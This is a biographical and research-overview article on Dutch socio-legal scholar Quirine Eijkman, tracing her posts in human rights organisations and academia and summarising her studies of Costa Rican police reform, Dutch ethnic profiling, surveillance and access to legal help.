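# Quirine Eijkman: a career in policing research, access to justice and human rights

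## Who is Quirine Eijkman, and what posts has she held?

Quirine Eijkman is a Dutch scholar of law and society. She is professor of Access to Justice at Hogeschool Utrecht, a university of applied sciences, and a former vice-chair of the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights (College voor de Rechten van de Mens, or "the Institute"), the independent national human rights body that opened in October 2012. She does socio-legal research, which studies how law works in practice through interviews, observation and surveys as well as legal texts. She has written about police reform, counter-terrorism and ethnic profiling (deciding whom to check based on race, colour or origin, without an objective justification), and later about people's access to legal help. For much of her career, she combined a university post with a job or board seat at a human rights organisation.

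### Law, the Yugoslavia tribunal and the Red Cross

Eijkman finished her degree in international and criminal law at VU Amsterdam in 2001. The date comes from the career summary at the back of *Toegang tot het recht gaat glocal* ("Access to justice goes glocal"), the printed text of her inaugural lecture at Hogeschool Utrecht (Eijkman, 2017). She also studied Dutch language and literature at VU Amsterdam, according to her Hogeschool Utrecht staff profile.

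*Curriculum Vitae*, which Eijkman compiled around the end of 2010 or in 2011, gives more detail on her early years. From March to August 2000 she was an intern at the registry of the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, the United Nations court that tried crimes from the wars of the 1990s, where she compared international and national criminal procedure. Her master's thesis, on the tribunal's pre-trial proceedings, earned an honourable mention for a prize of the Dutch Association of International Law. She also worked as a student assistant in VU's department of public international law.

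After graduating, she spent four months in Guatemala City as a volunteer for Camino Seguro, which runs an educational project for families who work at the city's rubbish dump. She later started a Dutch foundation to support it, which she chaired until 2007.

Her first legal job was at the Netherlands Red Cross, where she advised on international humanitarian law (the law of armed conflict) from November 2001 to March 2002. She also represented the Red Cross in a national coalition against the use of child soldiers, coordinated educational projects and dealt with the rules on who may display the Red Cross emblem. She returned in the summer of 2002 to help organise a conference on climate change and disaster preparedness.

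### The Utrecht doctorate

In 2002 Eijkman moved to Utrecht University as a junior lecturer and doctoral researcher at SIM, the university's human rights research institute. SIM's English name is the Netherlands Institute of Human Rights. It is separate from the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, a national public authority with legal duties, which she joined fifteen years later.

She stayed at SIM for five years. She taught a master's course on human rights violations by the police and did an internship with the Dutch police in Almere in 2003. In 2006 she was a guest researcher at a Latin American social science faculty in Costa Rica and at Tulane University in New Orleans. On 21 September 2007 she defended her thesis, a socio-legal study of public security, police reform and human rights in Costa Rica.

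Alongside her doctorate, Eijkman rose through the Nederlands Juristen Comité voor de Mensenrechten (NJCM), the Dutch section of the International Commission of Jurists. The commission is a worldwide organisation of judges and lawyers who defend human rights and the rule of law. The Dutch section does this work in the Netherlands, partly through a public interest litigation project. Eijkman joined its international relations group in 2002 and chaired it for a time, then became the section's vice-chair in 2005 and its chair in 2007. She remained chair until 2011, changing employers several times during those years.

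### Government advice and Amnesty International

Between 2007 and 2009, Eijkman set up as a freelance consultant under the name Justice Q&A, a sideline she still listed a decade later. One of her first commissions was a preparatory study on transitional justice for the Advisory Council on International Affairs (AIV), an independent body that advises the Dutch government and parliament on foreign policy. Transitional justice refers to the trials, truth commissions and reparations through which a society deals with past mass abuses.

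In 2008 Eijkman joined the staff of the Advisory Council on International Affairs as executive secretary of its Human Rights Committee. According to the council's *Human Rights Committee* page, the committee prepares advisory reports on international human rights developments, Dutch human rights policy and the role of international institutions, businesses and civil society. By Eijkman's account, she contributed to reports on transitional justice and the universality of human rights, and represented the committee at meetings in the Netherlands and abroad. Also in 2008, she supervised undergraduate research at the Roosevelt Academy, a college of Utrecht University, and taught a course on governance and law in Suriname.

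She then worked for Amnesty International's Dutch section from 2008 to 2009, as a senior policy officer in its Police and Human Rights Programme. She did research and policy work, lobbied, dealt with the press and advised outside organisations. She was now pressing for human rights standards in policing, having written her Utrecht thesis on how a police force takes up such standards.

### Leiden, counter-terrorism and a second spell at Amnesty

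In 2009 Eijkman became a senior researcher and lecturer at Leiden University's Centre for Terrorism and Counterterrorism in The Hague, which studies political violence and the measures states take against it. She taught master's courses on terrorism and human rights, and researched security measures and their effects on rights. This research included a study of ethnic profiling and Dutch law, done with the Open Society Justice Initiative, which litigates and campaigns on human rights. She also worked for the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT), a think tank in The Hague that researches how to prevent terrorism and advises on policy.

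Eijkman's longest academic affiliation before Hogeschool Utrecht was with Leiden University. In February 2017 she still listed a post at Leiden, by then at its Institute of Security and Global Affairs, which conducts research and teaching on security.

For part of this period she had a second job, as head of political affairs and press at Amnesty's Dutch section. This role was more public than her earlier one because the holder runs the section's dealings with politicians and journalists. She has also described herself as a former security adviser to the section. The dates of the political affairs job are uncertain, but she did not include it in her record of 2010 or 2011 and wrote of it as past by February 2017, so she must have held it between those dates. For at least some of that time she was also a researcher at Leiden, studying Dutch security policy while speaking for an organisation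 that campaigned on it. This overlap is relevant to her articles from those years, though it is common in human rights scholarship and she stated both affiliations openly.

### Professor at Hogeschool Utrecht

Hogeschool Utrecht appointed Eijkman as *lector* in access to justice around the beginning of 2016. Access to justice means people's ability to get the information, help and decisions they need to use their rights. Hogeschool Utrecht is a Dutch university of applied sciences, which trains students for professions such as social work, teaching and legal support, and a *lector* is a professor who leads one of its research groups. Eijkman's group, Toegang tot het Recht, belongs to the university's research centre for social innovation. The group was about a year old when she gave her inaugural lecture on 9 February 2017, so she had led it from the start or very nearly.

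In the lecture's closing pages, Eijkman looked back on "many years" in scholarship and social activism and thanked former colleagues from Amnesty and the Leiden centre. She also named organisations outside the university that she expected to challenge her group, including the probation service, an association of mediators in criminal cases and the Institute, which she joined three months later.

In the new post, Eijkman continued to pursue her older interests through two doctoral projects. Hogeschool Utrecht lists her as second supervisor of Gerdo Kuiper's University of Amsterdam thesis on security and the value of privacy, and of Daan Weggemans's Leiden thesis, *Computer Says No*, on authority in the use of digital risk profiles. A risk profile is a set of characteristics that officials use, often with an algorithm, to select people for checks. She also completed a postgraduate programme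 in creative leadership at THNK, a leadership school.

### The appointment to the Institute

In the spring of 2017, the cabinet appointed Eijkman to the Institute as both a new member and vice-chair for Research and Advice, on the advice of the justice minister, Blok. The Institute then had a chair, two vice-chairs and nine other members. The clearest account of her appointment is the Netherlands Helsinki Committee's *Quirine Eijkman Appointed Vice-Chairman of the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights* (2017), dated 11 May. The committee is a Dutch non-governmental organisation that promotes human rights and the rule of law in Europe, and Eijkman was one of its members.

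Eijkman called the appointment "a big honour" and said she was committed to monitoring "local human rights", a subject close to the theme of her February lecture.

The Institute falls administratively under the Ministry of Justice and Security, but according to the Commissie van onderzoek, a committee that the ministry appointed, it carries out its tasks independently. The governing law follows the Paris Principles, the international standards for national human rights bodies. Under them the Institute can investigate violations, monitor compliance, take public positions and inform the public without direction from the government. This independence is particularly important for a vice-chair because the cabinet appoints the vice-chair and is also one of the authorities the Institute monitors. Eijkman was responsible for research, monitoring and policy advice, while the other vice-chair led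 the handling of discrimination complaints.

In its 2017 announcement, the Netherlands Helsinki Committee introduced her as a professor at Leiden University and a lecturer at Hogeschool Utrecht, which is wrong, or at least misleading. By her own account she was a *lector* at Hogeschool Utrecht, and her stated rank at Leiden had been senior researcher and lecturer. The confusion probably arose because *lector* looks like the English "lecturer" but denotes a more senior post. The think tank ICCT also describes her as a "lecturer in Access to Law" at Hogeschool Utrecht in its undated profile, *Quirine Eijkman*.

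### Her current position

Eijkman kept the professorship while she served at the Institute and still holds it. Hogeschool Utrecht also lists her as *lector* on its page for *Onderzoek naar toegankelijke (rechts)hulp* (Eijkman, 2024), an article on accessible legal help that she wrote with colleagues for the journal *Justitiële verkenningen*.

Published profiles differ on whether she still holds her post at the Institute. ICCT still listed her as "vice-chairman of research & advice" in June 2026. One English version of her Hogeschool Utrecht profile lists her as "Vice-Chair and Committee Member", while the version online in June 2026 has "former deputy President". (Vice-chair, vice-chairman and deputy president are all translations of the same Dutch title, *ondervoorzitter*.) "Former" is more likely to be right, because organisations often leave old biographies online after someone changes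 jobs, but an employer has little reason to add "former" to a post that a staff member still holds. Neither organisation says when she left, so the length of her term is unknown.

Some of her advisory and supervisory roles may also have ended. Most of them are listed only in ICCT's profile, which is out of date on at least one point.

| Organisation | What it does | Her role | Who lists it |
|---|---|---|---|
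| NJCM | Defends human rights through legal work in the Netherlands | Advisory council | Eijkman in 2017, Hogeschool Utrecht, ICCT |
| Netherlands Helsinki Committee | Promotes human rights and the rule of law in Europe | Member | Eijkman in 2017, Hogeschool Utrecht |
| Delitelabs | Prepares refugees and migrants to start businesses | Advisory council | Eijkman in 2017 |
| Legal Aid Council | Administers subsidised legal aid | Advisory board | ICCT |
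| Privacy First | Campaigns for the right to privacy | Advisory board | ICCT |
| Intelligence and Security Services Supervisory Committee (CTIVD) | Checks whether the Dutch secret services act lawfully | Member of its knowledge circle | ICCT |
| Actual Damages Committee (CWS) | Advises on additional compensation for parents in the childcare benefits scandal | Member | ICCT |
| Foundation for Collective Actions for Mass Damage (ICAM) | Brings claims on behalf of large groups of people | Chair of the supervisory board | ICCT |

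In the childcare benefits scandal, the Dutch tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters, partly through automated risk selection. ICCT also lists a seat on the board of the organisation Open Justice among Eijkman's posts.

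## What did her research on policing and security examine?

Eijkman first studied how police apply human rights rules in practice. After her doctorate, she researched the Dutch police's powers to stop and search people, and then the cameras, databases and phone taps that governments use against terrorism.

### Police reform in Costa Rica

Her doctoral thesis, *We Are Here to Serve You!* (2007), examined how police in Costa Rica responded to the introduction of human rights standards. It treated the country as a "non-transitional" society, meaning one that is not emerging from dictatorship or civil war. Costa Rica had a stable democracy, no army and less violent crime than most of Latin America, so it seemed a favourable place for such reforms. The thesis was part of a larger project on human rights and policing in Latin America and, according to its preface, received financial support from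 the Dutch research council NWO.

Eijkman calls the reforms "police human rights strategies". They include community policing, codes of ethics, limits on the use of force, and new rules on recruitment and training. Governments often adopt such measures to control crime or win public support, but she still counts them as human rights strategies because they push officers towards respecting rights. The thesis examines four of them: selection and training, legal expertise, accountability and community policing.

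Eijkman treated the police organisation and each station as a "semi-autonomous" social field, a group that makes and enforces its own rules but is also subject to outside law. Officers have to consider both the law and their colleagues' expectations, which may conflict. In *A socio-legal perspective on Human Rights*, she acknowledged that the practical effect of police reform is hard to demonstrate. She concentrated on how officers complied with reforms or resisted them.

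The fieldwork took place in three periods between 2003 and 2006. Her study *El largo camino hacia la Policía Comunitaria* ("The long road to community policing"), published in Costa Rica in 2007, describes much of it. With the security minister's permission, she spent two and a half months at a police station in Hatillo, a poorer suburb of San José, and two months at a station in the city centre. She also observed at the police academy, sat in on neighbourhood meetings, and interviewed officers, civil servants and outside experts.

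Twenty interviewers questioned 516 adults in their homes across the metropolitan area in late 2004, using a sample that reflected its social classes. In a second survey, 193 police officers completed a questionnaire. They came from the central station and from courses at the academy, so their answers are less representative of the force as a whole.

### Why officers complied or resisted

In community policing, officers work with residents to prevent crime as well as respond to it. Costa Rica introduced it through two programmes. From the mid-1990s, the Community Security Programme offered residents a 20-hour course and helped them form neighbourhood committees. The government adapted the Proximity Policing Programme from a Spanish model and piloted it in 2001. This programme reorganised the Public Force, the country's largest preventive police force. In San José, 22 small stations replaced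 seven large ones, and officers had to get to know the people on a fixed beat.

Eijkman recounts a meeting in November 2003 at which a woman complained to the local police chief. She had phoned the station because a relative was harassing one of her neighbours, and the officer had told her the police had no time for such things. When she said she had completed the community security course, he replied that community security meant nothing to him. The chief, who had been urging residents to call their nearest station, blushed.

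The police questionnaire showed a similar distance between officers and residents. While 61% of the officers thought the committees helped the police, only 27% thought citizens understood police work, and 29% thought citizens respected their authority. Ordinary officers often told Eijkman that the committees were a matter for the chief or the station's community officer. She heard this even in Hatillo, where the government had first tried the programme.

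Some reasons for the resistance were practical. Officers complained of extra work for little reward, too few resources and residents who would not cooperate. The reformers had experimented with eight-hour shifts and postings closer to home, but officers still worked 12 hours at a time. Many at the central station worked for three weeks and then went home for a week. They often slept at the station and mixed mainly with one another, which left them little chance to build ties with the neighbourhood.

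Recruits learned about community policing in class, but they also marched, lined up and did boot-camp exercises that taught them to obey the hierarchy. The ministry gave priority to these recruits. Experienced officers who had never taken the basic course received only short workshops, although they needed the preparation most. They also felt that their younger colleagues did not respect their experience. One of them, aged 43, told Eijkman that she welcomed closer contact with the public but had grown used to "total control" and could not change.

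Eijkman concluded that officers' compliance depended on how the police organisation treated them and on whether the change served their professional interests. By this explanation, much of the responsibility for compliance lay with the ministry and senior officers, who controlled shifts, training and rewards.

Residents did not always help either. About 65,000 people nationwide had completed the course, but only 3% of residents in the metropolitan area belonged to a committee, and 88% wanted the police to be tougher on crime. One committee member called the police on Eijkman's survey interviewers, then grew angry when the officers would not arrest them. An earlier evaluation had found that residents of Hatillo felt safer and thought better of the police after the pilot. Laura Chinchilla, who co-wrote the evaluation, had launched the programme as vice-minister.

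A second strand of her research dealt with legal knowledge. In *'Around here I am the law!'* (2006), Eijkman examined how Costa Rica used legal training and advice from lawyers to try to turn officers without professional training into public officials whose main job was enforcing the law. According to RESDAL (2013), a Latin American research network on security and defence, a law of March 2001 set up a directorate of police lawyers and replaced military ranks with civilian ones. Eijkman titled one part of the corresponding thesis chapter "They Are Lawyers, Not Police Officers!", which suggests that officers did not fully accept these lawyers.

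In all four case studies, the thesis found that the reforms increasingly encouraged officers to comply with human rights, but that officers also resisted the changes. Older problems persisted, including corruption, political control, a fragmented organisation and dependence on foreign police aid. *Pitfalls of Police Reform in Costa Rica* (2017) adds that, because the country has no army, its overstretched police also have to handle external security.

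The community policing study gives strong evidence of what officers thought and how they behaved while Eijkman was there, but it does not establish whether they abused people less often after the reforms. She claimed only an indirect link, in that better relations with residents should, at least in theory, make abuse less likely.

### Ethnic profiling in the Netherlands

In *Has the Genie Been Let Out of the Bottle?* (2010), Eijkman argued that ethnic profiling was no longer taboo in Dutch politics. She cited calls to deport convicted criminals of Moroccan nationality and to single out young Antilleans in Rotterdam for searches. She was concerned that officers under such pressure would use ordinary, neutrally worded powers in a discriminatory way.

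She took her definition of profiling from the Open Society Institute, a foundation that funds human rights work. It covers officials who single people out by origin or religion, as well as policies that do not mention ethnicity but disproportionately affect particular groups without a legitimate law enforcement reason. Under this definition, a police force can engage in profiling even if none of its officers intends to.

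She then went through the powers that seemed most open to such use:

- **Identity checks.** Since 2005, everyone aged 14 or over has had to show identification when an officer reasonably needs it for police duties. The officer no longer has to suspect an offence.
- **Preventive searches.** Since 2002, mayors have been able to designate "security risk zones" where police may search anyone for weapons. A separate decree made airports and the main stations of the four largest cities permanent zones for terrorism investigations.
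- **Exclusion orders.** Authorities and private businesses can bar people from an area. Shopkeepers in the centre of The Hague did so 1,671 times in three years.
- **Data-mining.** Officials can link databases and search them for people who fit a profile.

The most concrete examples concern data mining. In 2006, the Dutch data protection authority temporarily allowed 21 municipalities to register young Antillean offenders by origin. The government then proposed a national index of Antilleans, but withdrew it after public opposition. It later emerged that officials had greatly overestimated the number of offenders, partly because they had included arrests at Schiphol airport. Parliament instead passed a general index of at-risk young people. One ground for registration was exposure to risks that are unusually common in particular ethnic groups. In Eijkman's view, this implicitly reintroduced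 ethnic distinctions.

Her evidence on how often the police profiled people was limited, and she acknowledged that there was little Dutch research. She relied mainly on a European Union survey that included 1,375 people from minorities in four Dutch cities. Among Muslims of Turkish origin, 25% said the police had stopped them in the previous year, and a quarter of those thought ethnicity was the reason. Among Muslims of North African origin, the figures were 26% and 39%. So about 6% of the first group and 10% of the second believed they had experienced ethnic profiling that year. These are people's impressions, which may overstate or understate how often it happened.

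An official evaluation of the identity law found no increase in discrimination. Eijkman questioned this result because it came from interviews with the officials who carried out the checks, and because minorities rarely file complaints.

### The legal argument and the security case

Dutch law did not explicitly forbid ethnic profiling, so Eijkman based her argument on more general rules. Article 1 of the constitution prohibits discrimination, as do several treaties that apply directly in the Netherlands. The European Convention on Human Rights originally banned discrimination only in connection with another right in the convention, such as liberty. Its Twelfth Protocol, which the Netherlands ratified in 2005, extended the ban to every act of a public authority.

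She also drew on privacy law. The convention allows the state to interfere with private life only when the law provides for it and the interference is necessary for a purpose such as public safety. Dutch law also allowed the police to process data on race only as a supplement to other information, and only when this was unavoidable.

Eijkman accepted that profiles are a legitimate tool that police often use successfully. Searches in Rotterdam and Amsterdam had turned up illegal weapons, and most of the people searched supported the practice up to a point. According to a footnote, selecting whom to search works better for policing than searching everyone. But she argued that the number of weapons found might not justify the police hours or the number of people searched, and that nobody had shown that the searches reduced crime. She also thought the system itself might amount to profiling,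 because the search zones tended to be in poor districts with large minority populations.

She also argued that a group's higher share of registered crime has no predictive value for any individual member. That wording is too strong, since a higher rate does shift the odds slightly. But if most members of the group have done nothing wrong, officers who select people by ethnicity will mostly stop innocent people. They also risk losing the trust of people whose help they need.

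The article ends with a warning and lists no recommendations, but it sets the standard that government action should rest on individual behaviour or objective evidence. It is less clear about profiles that combine ethnicity with other signs. Eijkman writes in one place that profiles based on ethnicity are discriminatory, and in another that authorities may draw distinctions if these are necessary, proportionate and effective.

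### Later evidence and court rulings

A Dutch court had to rule on this kind of mixed profile in 2021. DutchNews (2021) reported that the border police had taken Mpanzu Bamenga, a former Eindhoven city councillor, aside at Eindhoven airport on his way back from a conference in Rome. He is black, was wearing a suit and was walking fast, which later turned out to match the border police's idea of a "Nigerian money smuggler". Bamenga, another citizen, Amnesty International and other human rights organisations went to court together.

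The lower court ruled for the state. The border police nevertheless announced that November that they would stop using ethnic profiling, according to DutchNews' *Border police to stop using ethnic profiling ahead of talks with MPs* (2021). In February 2023, the Court of Appeal in The Hague overturned the ruling and forbade the border police to select people for these checks even partly because of their race. The appeal ruling supports the stricter reading of Eijkman's article, but it concerned checks on travellers from within the EU and did not deal with the other powers she had examined.

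Evidence that profiling happens has also grown. In a report with the Open Society Justice Initiative, Amnesty International (2013) described how people from visible minorities experience being singled out by police. The National Ombudsman, who handles complaints about the government, later investigated 159 reports of profiling. According to NL Times' *Ethnic profiling complaints must be taken more seriously* (2021), more than 75% of the people concerned had not filed a complaint because they thought it pointless. This supports Eijkman's doubt that a lack of complaints is reassuring. The Ombudsman considered it established that profiling occurs in the Netherlands.

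How often racial profiling occurs is still in dispute. The campaign group Controle Alt Delete notes in its *Dossier* on the subject that Dutch police do not systematically record their stops and that most studies are qualitative. Crime figures do not measure profiling either. Research reported by NL Times (2021) found that city boys of Moroccan or Antillean descent in lower vocational education were the most likely to become suspects. One of the researchers said profiling might be part of the explanation, but added that much police work starts with a call from the public. In such cases, the prejudice may be the caller's.

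### Surveillance and secret data collection

At Leiden, Eijkman and her colleague Daan Weggemans wrote *Visual surveillance and the prevention of terrorism* (2011), about cameras in public places. They warned of "panoptic" surveillance, in which a few people watch the many. They also argued that excessive or arbitrary camera use alienates citizens and makes them less likely to cooperate with the authorities.

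An ICCT commentary based on the article applies this argument to lone attackers such as Anders Breivik, who murdered 77 people in Norway in 2011. Preventing such attacks depends heavily on public cooperation. The commentary accepts that cameras can be valuable against terrorism, and proposes that authorities periodically review whether they are legal, necessary, proportionate and effective. Such reviews matter most for cameras that a government installed in response to a terrorist threat, since they may remain after the threat has receded.

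After the Boston Marathon bombing in 2013, the city's police chief, Edward Davis, again made the case for cameras. He urged American lawmakers to consider investing in visual surveillance and said that camera images neither lie nor forget, though he also recognised the risk of creating a police state mentality. Another ICCT commentary replied that cameras are much less effective against terrorism than people sometimes assume, and questioned whether more of them would have prevented the attack. Footage did help investigators identify the bombers afterwards, so the disagreement was partly between the value of cameras for identifying attackers and their value for preventing attacks.

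Eijkman's discussion paper *Counter-Terrorism, Technology and Transparency* (2012) covers biometrics, satellite technology, "smart" cameras and the storage of personal data. She described these technologies as powerful tools against terrorism that also give the state more social control. She therefore asked how the state can account for using them.

Secrecy makes that hard, as her 2010 article had already shown for phone taps. The Dutch intelligence services needed permission from a minister, or from a service chief who could delegate the decision, before they used special powers such as tapping. An independent supervisory committee, the CTIVD, checked their work afterwards. The public learned little of this. Only after a parliamentary motion did the government disclose that the civilian service had used 1,078 taps in 2009 and the military service 53. (The police, who work under different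 rules, tapped 26,425 numbers in 2008.)

Someone whom the police search in a risk zone knows about it and has six weeks to object or go to court. But the target of an intelligence service's phone tap has no reason to complain at the time, because the tap works only if it stays secret. The target depends on the minister to refuse unjustified requests and on the committee to find mistakes. Eijkman returned to this problem in a 2018 article for the *Utrecht Law Review* on access to justice and the interception of communications.

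Open source intelligence is information that agencies gather from publicly available sources, such as news sites and social media. It raises a related difficulty, because people who post something publicly may not expect an agency to collect it and combine it with other data. In *Open source intelligence and privacy dilemmas*, Eijkman and Weggemans asked whether police and intelligence services' growing reliance on such information called for a new look at state accountability. *Security versus privacy*, the introduction to the same journal issue, welcomes new monitoring technology from a security perspective. It also asks whether people can see the data that authorities hold on them, and whether the existing checks on public and private bodies will be adequate in future.

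The cover of *Informatiesamenleving* (2022), an issue of the Dutch police journal *Tijdschrift voor de Politie* on emerging technology, quotes Eijkman as saying that those who buy such technology have a duty to account for it.

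## What does she study as professor of access to justice?

As *lector* in access to justice at Hogeschool Utrecht, Eijkman studies why people often cannot use their legal rights. She had already come across this problem in her work on secret phone taps. Her newer research covers everyday matters such as debts, rent or help at home, and the social workers and legal advisers people turn to first.

### The programme of 2017

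In her inaugural lecture, Eijkman used the United Nations Development Programme's definition of access to justice, which is people's ability to seek a remedy for their grievances through formal and informal institutions. A court is a formal institution, while an ombudsman or an online mediator is an informal one. She thought the Dutch debate was too narrow because it dealt mainly with court fees and cuts to subsidised legal aid. For her, access also depends on whether people know they may complain, whether they manage to do so and whether anyone carries out the decision. Human rights treaties guarantee a fair trial and an effective remedy, but not access to justice as such.

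"Glocal" combines "global" and "local". Eijkman borrowed the idea from the sociologist Roland Robertson, who used it to describe how worldwide developments and local practice become entangled. One of her examples is children who stay at home because no school has a suitable place for them. The UN children's rights convention gives them a right to education. In the Netherlands, a school in their region is supposed to provide it in a form that suits them, but children and parents cannot always enforce this.

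She also applied the term to the Brexit vote and to the cult following in Japan of Miffy, the cartoon rabbit from Utrecht. A concept this broad explains little by itself, but it does draw attention to the fact that a town hall or a school often decides whether someone gets what a treaty entitles them to.

Many of the barriers she named follow from a reform of January 2015, which made municipalities responsible for social support, youth services and helping people with disabilities into work. The government also expected residents to rely more on themselves and their own networks. Eijkman doubted that everyone could manage the legal side of this, though she acknowledged that the average Dutch person copes reasonably well. People have to recognise that an everyday problem may have legal implications, know where to find help and feel confident enough to act. They usually also have to describe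 their grievance online or in writing, which is hard for the 1.3 million people in the Netherlands with low literacy. People on average incomes can get stuck too, because they often have slightly too much money to qualify for subsidised legal aid, and long-running legal advice is expensive.

Other barriers come from the way local authorities work. Officials often discuss a request for support at the applicant's kitchen table, and the municipality may have hired a private company to hold these talks, so the applicant may not know who formally decides. Eijkman welcomed quick and humane solutions, but she thought decentralisation seemed partly aimed at reducing legal resistance from residents, since an informal talk can settle a dispute before anyone lodges an objection. She had similar concerns about the tailored plans for former prisoners, potentially violent extremists and people who cause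 a nuisance. The authorities do not always clearly inform these people, who have little legal protection.

She proposed three lines of research:

- how global developments affect access to justice locally, including in small businesses and online;
- how far people can handle legal problems themselves;
- how local professionals and volunteers act as gatekeepers to the law.

The gatekeepers matter because their help can have legal consequences they did not intend. Eijkman gave the example of people with a mild intellectual disability and an addiction who cause trouble in their neighbourhood. A support team may try its best to help them, but the information it gathers can contribute to them losing their social housing. A social worker who suggests mediation instead of a formal complaint may also be steering the client, even if the social worker means well.

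The lecture set out a research agenda, so it contained few findings. Eijkman wanted the research to start from the experience of users and professionals. Her group and the university's law institute had set up a Legal Empowerment Lab, where lecturers turned their professional contacts into research projects for students. Other early projects dealt with the quality of mediation in criminal cases and the legal knowledge of start-ups.

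### Social workers as gatekeepers

The idea of gatekeepers led to an interview study in the city of Utrecht. In *Social Workers as Local Human Rights Actors?*, Dibbets, Eijkman and colleagues (2021) asked how social workers respond to barriers that keep clients from getting care. Alicia Dibbets, an independent human rights researcher, was the lead author, and Dorien Claessen and Majda Lamkaddem of Hogeschool Utrecht were the other co-authors. Eijkman, by then vice-chair of the Institute, wrote in her personal capacity.

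Utrecht had 18 neighbourhood teams, run by a company working for the municipality. Residents could ask them for help with anything from loneliness to debt or domestic violence. A social worker first checked whether relatives, volunteers or basic services could provide enough support. If not, the team itself could help the client, and if that wasn't enough either, the social worker arranged specialist care. Most of the staff had trained to provide care but had no specific training in deciding who was entitled to it.

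The researchers found candidates on LinkedIn and approached 17 social workers and eight team leaders. Between November 2017 and January 2018, they interviewed 12 of the social workers and four of the team leaders. Because Dutch social workers rarely think of their work in terms of human rights, the researchers asked about obstacles to care. They then judged the answers against a UN committee's standards, which require public services to be available, accessible to everyone, suited to different groups and of good quality.

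They identified three obstacles: budget cuts had restricted specialist care, staff might overestimate how well clients could cope alone, and social workers might lack the expertise to recognise what clients needed.

Seven of the 12 social workers appeared to accept the restrictions on specialist care as the new normal. One said that home visits by the team could replace those of a specialist service. Four described a more "business-like" attitude, reminding clients of their own responsibility. But seven of the 12 also explained how they got specialist care for someone who really needed it, by knowing the rules well, looking for another route within them and arguing the case to colleagues. Based on the interview numbers in the article, six people belonged to both groups, so most of those who appeared to accept the restrictions also helped some clients get specialist care.

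They also applied the idea of self-reliance flexibly, although the law uses it to decide how much support someone gets. Seven said the municipality's ideal was not always achievable. For one client, self-reliance might mean getting out of the house, and for another, offering a visitor a cup of tea. To make up for gaps in their knowledge, they took colleagues along on home visits, formed small specialist groups or consulted outside experts. One team leader said that a client with an intellectual disability might hide it by dismissing every suggestion as "bullshit", and that an inexperienced social worker could mistake this for unwillingness and close the file.

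Dibbets and colleagues concluded that social workers both strengthen and weaken their clients' rights. Their flexibility helps individual clients, but it also makes access to care depend on which social worker a client gets. Only two of the 12 mentioned raising problems with the municipality, though team leaders did so more often. None of the interviewees seemed aware that the obstacles could add up for people with several problems.

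The sample was small and came from one city, and the researchers interviewed no clients. The study is good evidence of how social workers understand their role, but weaker evidence of how often their creativity succeeds, since people tend to remember the clients they managed to help.

### Two doctorates on the same question

Eijkman co-supervised the doctorates that Claessen and Dibbets completed at Utrecht University in October 2025. Claessen (2025) defended her thesis, *Human Rights at the Kitchen Table*, on 1 October. It combined interviews with anthropological fieldwork in the neighbourhood teams of a medium-sized municipality in the province of Utrecht.

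Claessen studied the home visits at which social workers assess requests for support, many of them from people with disabilities. The visits are informal, but they lead to a formal legal decision that affects the applicant's rights under the UN disability convention, which the Netherlands ratified in 2016. Her main finding is that the teams are important human rights actors, whether or not they see themselves that way or knowingly apply human rights. Her fieldwork partly fills a gap in the Utrecht study, which relied on what social workers said about themselves.

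In her thesis *Social Workers as Local Human Rights Actors*, defended on 28 October, Dibbets (2025) added three other studies to the Utrecht interviews. She found that freedom to decide lets social workers consider each client's needs, but can also lead to unequal treatment when stereotypes influence them. Stricter rules would therefore not solve this, because they would also remove the freedom to help. Dibbets considers professional autonomy and knowledge of human rights crucial to good practice.

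In *Public Service Professionals as Human Rights Actors* (2024), Dibbets found that UN treaty bodies and special rapporteurs take a narrow view of these professionals' roles. She argued that this may limit what social workers can contribute.

### From front-line help to a lawyer

Eijkman has made a similar argument about legal advice. In their 2024 article for *Justitiële verkenningen*, Eijkman and Esther van Eijk, a researcher in her group, point out that many people in the Netherlands, especially disadvantaged people, depend on local front-line services for legal help. These services give information and advice, while lawyers and other second-line helpers assist with legal proceedings. Many clients therefore reach a lawyer through a front-line adviser. Someone who speaks little Dutch or struggles with computers may have trouble reaching that adviser, and so may never be referred to a lawyer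 or a court. That person still has the right to go to court but cannot use it. Eijkman and Van Eijk see this as a problem for the rule of law and democracy as well.

Eijkman, Van Eijk and Lamkaddem set out the evidence in more detail in "De hindernisbaan naar rechtshulp vinden" ("Finding the obstacle course to legal help"), an article in the issue *Het recht als struikelblok* (2026) of *Rechtstreeks*, a journal for the Dutch judiciary. About a third of the population qualifies for subsidised legal aid and can go to the Juridisch Loket, a free national legal help desk with some 30 branches. Only about half of the 342 municipalities have *sociaal raadslieden*, advisers who help residents with benefits, forms and legal questions. Hogeschool Utrecht's *Tussen burgers en recht lokaal* describes how these advisers also support the social workers in neighbourhood teams, who may find the law hard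 to follow themselves.

Much of the statistical evidence comes from a survey that the WODC, the justice ministry's research centre, runs every five years. In WODC's *Geschilbeslechtingsdelta 2024*, 61% of respondents had had at least one legal problem in the previous five years. They named barriers including stress, lack of time and not knowing the right route. According to the *Rechtstreeks* article, the share who dealt with a problem themselves fell from 49% in 2019 to 44% in 2024. Only 3% went to court, half the share in 2003. Earlier analyses found that people who qualified for subsidised aid took action less often than people with legal insurance or union membership. People were also less likely to seek help against the government than against another private person.

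However, the share of people who used some form of help rose from 38% in 2019 to 44% in 2024, and the authors accept that many legal problems do not require help. The survey also does not measure how often front-line advisers fail to refer people who need a lawyer, although this matters most to their argument. The closest evidence is a 2025 study of a Rotterdam neighbourhood by the foundation De Verre Bergen. It found that poor health, language problems, fear, distrust and the lack of a supportive network together kept residents from getting legal help. Many never looked for it or gave up after the first steps, even when they knew they might be in the right.

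The group has also compared residents' needs with the help that municipalities offer, in *Eerstelijns sociaaljuridische ondersteuning in Nederland* (Lamkaddem, van Eijk and Eijkman, 2024), a study for Divosa, the association of municipal social services managers. According to a written question in the Tweede Kamer (2025), the lower house of parliament, the study found less easily accessible legal help in poorer municipalities and in those with relatively many victims of the childcare benefits scandal. In reply to other questions from the Tweede Kamer, the government said that the study alone could not establish legal inequality, but gave extra reason to discuss how to match services to needs. That caution is fair, since residents may also find help in a neighbouring town or by telephone, though people in these municipalities are the least likely to be able to pay for a lawyer instead.

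The authors think research can help by examining the services themselves more closely. Researchers have so far mostly studied which kinds of people do not seek help and what problems they have, and far less often whether the help on offer suits them. Eijkman's group plans to investigate this with a foundation for research on the justice system. The authors already recommend that social and legal services work together permanently to provide free help close to home, in several languages and with support for digital tasks.

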